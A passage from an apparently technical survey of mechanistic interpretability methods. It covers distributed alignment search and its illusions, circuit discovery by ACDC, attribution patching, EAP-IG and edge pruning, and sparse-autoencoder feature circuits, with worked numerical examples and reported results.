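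These experiments go further than the theorem in one respect, since untrained networks don't solve the task. But one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

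The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this if there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, but otherwise they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody yet knew of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, which gives the restriction some practical support. However, researchers who search mostly with linear maps would be slow to find one.

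### A direction that the network does not use

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching a single direction can change the output through a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs.

Take a layer with two neurons. The first differs between the base and the source, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. Now copy only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from the source:

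| Run | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 |
| Source | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with both neurons copied from the source | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with only the diagonal direction copied | 0 | 1 |

The base's coordinate along the diagonal is −0.71 and the source's is 0.71. Changing the base's coordinate to match the source's adds 1 to each neuron, which switches on the second one. Copying only the diagonal component therefore changes the output, even though copying the whole activation does not. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. Their illusory direction is the sum of the two, and a search that rewards changes in the output will tend to find it.

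One example comes from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. DAS searched for the order of the names in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the wrong name was ahead on average.

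| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction without the part that later weights ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, while the MLP direction loses most of it. This problem can easily arise in MLPs. This one has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

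### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations will usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, since nothing in training prevents it. In their view, Makelov and colleagues found a fact about the network's geometry.

They also argue that the test for illusions can reject a sound direction. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which has three neurons with activations ($x$, 0, $x$) and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. The third neuron carries the signal, but when they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, only 20% of the effect remained. With an input of 1 and a source of 5, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

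This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the line that this vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but the output is then exactly 5, so no effect is lost. The test still cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this toy network, because the network has only one output and so the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment.

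The objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues would report that DAS had found nothing there. They also point out that the right name's lead over the wrong one can halve without changing the answer, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only encode "give the source's answer", so directions should be trained on many examples and tested on others.

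Makelov and colleagues anticipated the point about accuracy, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter if patching it removes half of the lead, even if the answer never changes. This seems right for circuits in general, but it doesn't show that the MLP direction matters, because patching the whole MLP slightly increased the lead. The direction shows what the MLP could do under an artificial intervention. That may interest someone who wants to steer the model, but it doesn't belong in a graph of how the model normally identifies the name.

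### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general control. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

These effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of copying the whole activation, when summed over a full set of perpendicular directions. So one direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

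For instance, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. The whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does the direction of $\Delta$. But the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. A method that maximizes the effect will select the halfway direction, even though it isolates the variable less cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on the last state before the output in 14 models, for 1,168 combinations of model and task. With the usual DAS objective, the direction had a larger effect than the whole activation in 1,103 of them. The median ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole activation's effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to aim for the whole activation's effect, the median result was within 3% of it.

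In six smaller models, DAS also changed the output at 4,300 of 18,221 locations where copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

They recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, in case the location matters only in combination.
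2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this, and don't count any excess as extra evidence.
3. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't conclude that the network uses the location.

Testing on new examples does not replace this control. On a task about cities and their attributes, the excess persisted on the test prompts in 223 of 224 cases, because the direction relies on geometry that all the examples share. Accuracy can also fail to reveal the excess, because it cannot rise further once the patch gives the predicted answer on every pair.

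However, a direction whose effect exceeds that of the whole activation may still be the right one. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered sound is an example. The comparison with the whole activation also works only when the predicted answer is the source's own answer. Testing for a carry requires pairs where swapping the carry gives 32 and swapping everything gives 77, so the whole activation is no longer a suitable reference. In such cases the remaining controls are a linear map, test pairs with new names or numbers, and the same search on an untrained copy of the network.

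### Narrowing the search with optimal transport

These controls add computation to a method that already needs a separate training run for each location. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces the number of runs by first finding the locations where swaps have roughly the right effects.

The method records how swapping each variable in the causal model changes the algorithm's output across many input pairs, then does the same for each candidate location in the network. The resulting lists of effects can be compared directly because they all describe changes in the same output. Optimal transport, a technique for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, matches the variables to the locations with the most similar effects. A variable can be split across several locations, and in large searches irrelevant locations can stay mostly unmatched.

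PLOT produces a table of weights. The researcher uses a separate set of pairs to decide how many of the top locations to include and how strongly to intervene on them. In larger networks the search runs in stages, for example first over layers and then over groups of dimensions in the best layer. PLOT can produce the final intervention without training a rotation, or it can only be used to choose the layer where DAS should run.

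| Task | Method | Average IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two pairs of objects | PLOT | 0.993 | 4 seconds |
| | Full DAS | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Adding four-bit numbers | PLOT | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
| | Full DAS | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B | PLOT | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
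| | Full DAS | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

For the last two tasks, the PLOT rows show the two-stage version, which searches over principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The third task is the most relevant to language models because the first two use very small networks. On the third task, using PLOT to guide DAS cut the time by a factor of 20 and lowered the average IIA by about two points. IIA fell from 0.922 to 0.881 for the variable representing the right option's position and did not change for the variable representing its letter.

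PLOT alone is less impressive on this task, where a simpler method that learns a mask over principal components reached 0.857 in 15 minutes. PLOT is therefore mainly useful for choosing where to run DAS. The locations it selects still need the controls described above, because a location can have a similar effect on the output even if the network doesn't normally use it.

### Automating the hypothesis

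Sun, Huang and colleagues introduced HyperDAS in 2025 to automate more of the location search. It trains a hypernetwork, a second neural network that selects the token positions and the subspace for a given concept. Researchers no longer have to try positions one by one, but the search is also more flexible. Sutter and colleagues cite the HyperDAS paper among those raising the concern that such methods may add information to a network instead of revealing what it contains.

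Neither PLOT nor HyperDAS generates the causal model. The model stays fixed throughout Chang and colleagues' experiments, and if it is wrong, a faster search only reveals the poor match sooner. Bucketing can also show that a variable is missing and which inputs depend on it, but a person usually still has to recognize what those inputs have in common.

Language-model agents could do some of that work. The agent that Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested explains only individual components of a circuit that someone has already found, which is easier than proposing a complete algorithm with variables and rules. An agent could presumably also read the inputs in each bucket, suggest a new variable and run DAS again.

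Having an agent search for causal models would reduce the need for a person to guess the mechanism, but someone would still have to choose the task, the inputs, the kinds of variable allowed and the standard for accepting a match. That standard would also matter more, because a researcher might test four causal models, as in the Alpaca study, while an agent could test thousands, and some would score well by chance. Researchers would therefore need to test the final candidates on input pairs that the agent had not used to select them.

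## Starting without a hypothesis: searching the network's own components

A researcher who cannot guess how a network does a task can search its computation graph for the parts that affect the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it, and a measure of how strongly the network shows it.
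2. Choose the grain of the graph, for example heads and MLPs, single neurons, or a separate node for each token position.
3. Patch nodes and edges repeatedly, and remove whatever the behaviour does not need.

They automated the third step. One example is the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. They measure the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. In the alternative inputs, the first year ends in "01", so almost every ending is valid.

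### Cutting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph.
2. At the node nearest the output, cut one incoming edge by giving the node the value that this edge carries on the alternative input.
3. Compare the next-token probabilities with those of the full network, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
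4. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for the next node back.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from alternative inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested the edges also changed the result.

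The order in which ACDC tests edges affects which ones it keeps, because it tests each edge in a graph changed by its earlier cuts. Take the saturating unit from the discussion of redundant causes, $B = \tanh(A_1 + A_2)$, with both inputs at 2. Cutting $A_1$ lowers $B$ by only 0.035, so ACDC may discard that edge. Cutting $A_2$ then lowers $B$ by 0.964, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested $A_2$ first, it would have kept $A_1$ instead. In either order, its graph shows only one of the two causes.

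A similar backward search works on image classifiers. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, removed or weakened the outgoing weights of each neuron or image channel. They kept the ones whose removal significantly lowered a class's score, then moved back a layer.

### Estimating every edge from gradients

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge, which is slow in large models. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If patching changes a node's activation from $a$ to $a'$, the first-order Taylor approximation of the output measure is

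$$m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big) \approx m(x) + (a' - a)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Subtracting $m(x)$ from both sides gives the indirect effect on the left and the gradient times the change in activation on the right. A single backward pass, the same operation used in training, computes the gradient for every activation in the network.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges. The input to a node $v$ is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ shifts $v$'s input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are $u$'s outputs on the two inputs, the edge's score is

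$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}.$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages these scores over all input pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. It recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

This success is surprising because the estimates are poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.27 between the estimated and measured effects, and the estimated effects were about twice the size of the measured ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes the good results to the ranking of the edges, which matters more for choosing a circuit than the size of each score.

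EAP also cannot use the KL divergence as its measure. On the original input, before any patching, the divergence from the full network is 0. This is the minimum, so the gradient is 0 for every edge.

### When the gradient is flat

A gradient estimate can be far off when a function saturates. Suppose $m = \tanh(a)$, where the activation $a$ is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative one. Patching lowers $m$ from 0.995 to 0. But the slope at $a = 3$ is only 0.0099, so the estimated effect is 0.0099 × (0 − 3) = −0.030. Attribution patching would therefore discard a node that accounts for nearly all of the output.

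Integrated gradients, a technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a prediction, avoids this by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. The total change in a function equals the integral of its slope, so the estimate approaches the true effect as the number of points grows.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Actual patching | −0.995 |
| Slope at $a = 3$ | −0.030 |
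| Slope at $a = 0$ | −3.000 |
| Average slope at 5 points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0) | −0.697 |
| Average slope at 50 points | −0.965 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this technique with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. With $x$ and $x'$ now standing for the token vectors of the two inputs, the score is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial (\text{input of } v)} \bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')}.$$

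The bar means that the gradient comes from a run on a blend of the two inputs. Blending changes every activation at once, so the score is not quite the effect of changing one edge. This can help when causes are redundant. Suppose that $A_1$ and $A_2$ fall together from 2 to 0 in the unit $B = \tanh(A_1 + A_2)$. The average slope is about 0.25, so with enough points each edge scores about −0.5, and the two scores add up to the joint effect of −0.999. Actual patching gives each edge only −0.035, and plain EAP gives it −0.003.

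On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG with five points produced circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was largest when EAP missed an essential edge. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP.

EAP-IG did not always match actual patching. On indirect object identification, its faithfulness levelled off at around 0.6 with the logit difference as the measure, while circuits based on actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8. On a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while circuits based on actual patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have reached this score by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

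### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature:

$$\text{effect} \approx \delta^{\top} \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the saturating example, this moves the estimate only from −0.030 to −0.118. But the correction is three times as large as the original estimate, which is a warning that neither can be trusted. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score to decide which nodes need more work. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.977, much closer than integrated gradients with the same five points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

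They also found that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the neuron alone therefore made the estimates worse.

More accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee a better circuit, because building a circuit means patching thousands of edges at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which uses a few actual patches to correct the other estimates, notes that this caveat applies to its own results.

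### Learning which edges to keep together

ACDC and attribution both judge edges individually. Edge pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead trains a mask over all the edges at once. Each edge from $j$ to $i$ has a weight $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and the input to node $i$ becomes

$$\sum_j \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big],$$

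where $y_j$ is node $j$'s output in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the alternative input. A weight of 1 keeps the edge, 0 replaces its value entirely, and 0.3 gives a mixture. Training leaves the network's own parameters fixed and adjusts the mask to keep the KL divergence from the full network low while removing a target share of the edges. Random noise and clipping push most weights close to 0 or 1, and a threshold then rounds them.

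The researchers added a second mask over whole nodes, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

On indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates, edge pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, for evaluating Boolean expressions. It found one circuit for prompts that gave instructions and another for prompts that gave examples. Each matched the model's performance with about 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each worked fairly well on the other kind of prompt.

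Optimizing the edges together doesn't recover every redundant cause, because the pressure to remove edges favours keeping only one of two interchangeable edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents JuntaLearner, a method that looks for the sets of heads that do the most damage when patched at the same time. It starts with large sets, to find effects that need several heads, and then shrinks them to rank the individual heads.

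The method can also hold some later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate for the patch. This reversed a result in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. With ordinary patching, the backup name-movers had a larger effect than the main ones, 0.74 logits against 0.14. With other heads held fixed, the main ones had the larger effect, 1.16 logits against 0.60.

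Researchers often combine these methods. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution to narrow the graph and then edge pruning to extract the circuit, which saves time without reducing faithfulness. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that a graph-learning method recovers fewer of the known edges than the simpler ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG do in circuits of the same size.

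### One pruning policy for many behaviours

All these methods repeat the search for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained one pruning policy for GPT-2 small using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward.

For each behaviour, EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step the policy can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every remaining edge that leads out of one component, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks, but falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. The policy was trained on twelve behaviours, four variants each of indirect object identification, greater-than and completing Python documentation.

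Khadka then froze the policy and tested it on seven other behaviours. For the prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which should be completed with "he", the policy kept 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997. The circuit included all seven components that earlier researchers had named. On a simple syllogism it kept 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of only 0.826, but eighty more rounds of training on that task reduced the circuit to 290 edges and raised faithfulness to 0.920. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the KL divergence with every edge cut, so these scores can't be compared with scores based on logit differences.

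The policy learned something general about pruning. On six of the seven new behaviours, policies trained from scratch for 200 rounds still kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges as it did. The trained policy also did more than copy the attribution ranking. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made from the same number of top-ranked edges.

ACDC nevertheless found smaller circuits on nine of the ten. The table shows how many edges each method needed for a faithfulness of 0.9 on five of them. For the three new behaviours, the last column gives results with the extra training.

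| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached | 290 |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (0.72) | Not reached (0.89) | Not reached (0.89 with 650 edges) |

The EAP-IG column uses scores based on logit differences. With KL divergence instead, EAP-IG did reach 0.9 on the last task, but needed all 3,000 edges.

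Khadka doesn't claim that the policy finds the smallest circuits or uses the least compute. Attribution removes about nine tenths of the graph before the policy starts, which limits what the policy can find. Khadka left out induction, the copying of repeated text, because a faithful circuit would have required about 16,000 candidate edges. All the behaviours come from GPT-2 small, so the results don't show that the policy would work on another network.

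### From a list of edges to an explanation

The output of each of these searches is a list of nodes or edges. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the list might include:

- Head 9.6 → output
- Head 9.9 → output
- Head 10.7 → output

Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. The list shows where part of the computation happens, but not what information passes along the edges. For example, it doesn't show that heads 9.6 and 9.9 copy the right name, or that head 10.7 counteracts this.

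Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out these roles before ACDC existed. They used path patching, which changes a head's contribution along chosen paths only. The replacement values came from sentences with three different names, in which there is no single right answer. Starting from the output, they alternated between finding heads and testing what those heads do:

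| Question | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which heads affect the output directly? | Patch only each head's direct paths to the output | Three heads favour the right name and two oppose it |
| Where do the three get their information? | Measure their attention weights | They give the right name an average weight of 0.59 |
| Do they copy the name? | Apply each head's weights to the vector for a name and see which tokens it promotes | The name is among the top five over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
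| What controls their attention? | Patch the paths from each earlier head to their queries | Four heads steer attention away from the repeated name |

Tracing further back through the network, they found heads that detect the repetition. When they ablated the three main heads, the name-movers, they also discovered the backup heads. In total, they identified 26 heads in seven classes, which together carry out a short algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

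Conmy and colleagues later ran ACDC on this task, and every head it recovered was already in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The search can therefore replace much of the patching, but most of the work in the table is of other kinds. To show that a head copies names, for example, someone had to suspect that it does and design a test. Researchers still need hypotheses about the mechanism, but they form them after the search, about one component at a time.

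Even this explanation is incomplete because it covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not determine what those MLPs contribute.

### What "hypothesis-free" leaves to the researcher

The choices made before a search can also contain assumptions about the mechanism. To remove a head's information, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with its average over sentences with three different names. Ordinary task sentences all repeat one name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information and hidden the heads that detect repetition. Choosing the three-name sentences required some idea that repetition might matter.

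Most methods also need matched pairs of inputs. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that circuit discovery has been largely confined to a few standard tasks because such pairs are hard to write. Eleven of the thirteen methods in their toolkit need them.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the pairs with paraphrases. They compute the gradient of the output measure with respect to the network's weights and average it over several wordings of each prompt. They then apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions a set of vectors share, and rank heads and MLP weights by how much they contribute to those directions. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit. But researchers still have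 to decide which sentences count as paraphrases, and the output measure may still compare the right answer with a wrong one they chose.

The standard search also assumes, less obviously, that the network handles every example in a dataset in the same way. It averages scores over the whole dataset and returns one circuit, whether or not the examples share a mechanism. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) calls the search "hypothesis-driven" because of this assumption.

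Rai and colleagues first ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a dataset that mixed two clearly different tasks, half addition and half entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then says what a given box contains. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
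|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the mixed data gave a single circuit that is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a graph describes one mechanism.

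They then compared circuits within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each variant. For 136 pairs of variants in three models, they checked whether each circuit was as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
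|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Some failures may also come from EAP-IG, which can miss edges that matter.

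Rai and colleagues address this problem by deriving the groups from the data. For each example, they compute EAP-IG scores and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then cluster examples with similar edges and run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, this gave seven clusters, each containing examples from only one task. The method also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those pairs, the new circuits clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs when the same data was grouped randomly. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

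Clustering removes the assumption that a task has one mechanism, but it requires other assumptions. The clusters are meaningful only if attribution scores reflect the mechanism, and they depend on the clustering algorithm and its settings. In the tests within a task, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the number of variants they had written. They therefore treat each cluster as a hypothesis. Someone still has to study the cluster's examples or circuit to find out what the examples have in common, and some clusters may have no description that a person would understand.

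## Building graphs from learned features or single neurons

After a search over attention heads and MLPs, someone still has to work out what each part does. The alternative is to first find units that a person can interpret, without deciding in advance what they should represent, and then build the graph from those units.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) tried an early version of this on image classifiers in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*. An autoencoder is a small network that turns its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. They trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of a classifier, with penalties that favoured codes made of a few compact image regions, and treated each part of the code as a concept. They ran many images through the classifier, setting each concept to zero with a probability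 of 0.1, and fitted a causal model to the results. In a pedestrian detector, a concept that seemed to mark a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the output, while one for feet had an effect of 0.0007.

Harradon and colleagues decided the possible edges beforehand, letting each layer's concepts depend only on those in the previous layer. They also reduced each concept to two values. Later methods compute the edges from the network's own gradients, so they don't need a separate causal model.

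### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of these methods use a sparse autoencoder, whose code has many more entries than the activation vector but uses only a few of them at a time. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_D$ is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

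$$\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, so it penalizes using more features than necessary. The columns of $W_D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations smaller and the columns longer.

The earlier example of superposition, with three concepts in two neurons, shows why the penalty matters. An animal name gives the neuron activations (−0.87, 0.5). If the autoencoder has learned the three directions, multiplying by $W_E$ gives −0.5 for capitalized words, 1 for animal names and −0.5 for digits. ReLU turns this into the code (0, 1, 0), which reconstructs the input exactly. The code (1, 2, 1) also reconstructs it exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. The activations sum to 1 in the first code and 4 in the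 second, so the penalty favours the first, in which only the animal-name feature is active.

Marks and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They trained each autoencoder on about 2 billion tokens to represent a vector of 512 numbers using 32,768 features. The reconstructions missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The difference between an activation and its reconstruction, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the error term.

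### From features to a circuit

To build a sparse feature circuit, Marks and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose an output measure and a set of inputs, in pairs if possible.
2. Rewrite each activation vector as the sum of its features and the error term. This doesn't change the output, because the sum equals the original vector.
3. Treat every feature and every error term as a node, separately at each token position if the sentences follow a template.
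4. Estimate the indirect effect of every node from gradients, and keep the nodes above a threshold.
5. Do the same for the edges between the remaining nodes.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at the text where they are active and the tokens they promote.

For a simple edge from $u$ to $d$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u' - u),$$

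where $u'$ is the activation on the alternative input. Suppose patching raises $u$ by 3, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.4, and each unit of $d$ raises the output measure by 0.5. The edge's estimated effect is then 0.6. Between two residual-stream nodes, the method also subtracts whatever passes through the attention or MLP nodes in between, so that it doesn't count the same effect twice.

On subject-verb agreement, a feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors features, because each error term counts as one node but contains a whole vector. The ablations also started at layer 2, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

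The researchers fully annotated one circuit, for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular, and others detect the boundary of the relative clause. Attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the right verb form. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. Although each step in the resulting circuit has a clear explanation, its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it doesn't explain most of the behaviour.

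The features were easier to interpret than the neurons. People with machine-learning experience rated their interpretability from 0 to 100, giving random features an average of 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62.3, while neurons from the corresponding circuit averaged 30.2.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Readable nodes also help a person decide which ones a model should not use. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed using gender alone.

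The circuit for the classifier's decisions contained 67 features. The researchers read examples for each and judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including one active on female-related words in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero and kept the others, such as one for "nurse" and "RN". The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be about 50%. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

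| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| With 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| With 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing neurons worked less well than removing features, even though the researchers used gender labels from the balanced data to choose the neurons and not the features. They needed the labels because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. When they used the labels to select 55 features, profession accuracy was the same as with the features chosen by hand, but accuracy on the worst group was lower (62.9%).

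This is better evidence for the labels than a high interpretability score, because the edit depended on people understanding the features correctly. But the researchers knew that gender was the problem, and gendered words are easy to recognize. A less familiar shortcut might have been harder to spot among the 67 features.

They also automated the choice of behaviour, so nobody had to propose a task in advance. They clustered passages of text by Pythia's internal states while it predicted the next token, then built a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. The graph for numbered lists that Mueller later extended is one of these circuits. People still had to interpret the circuits, and how to evaluate them remained an open question.

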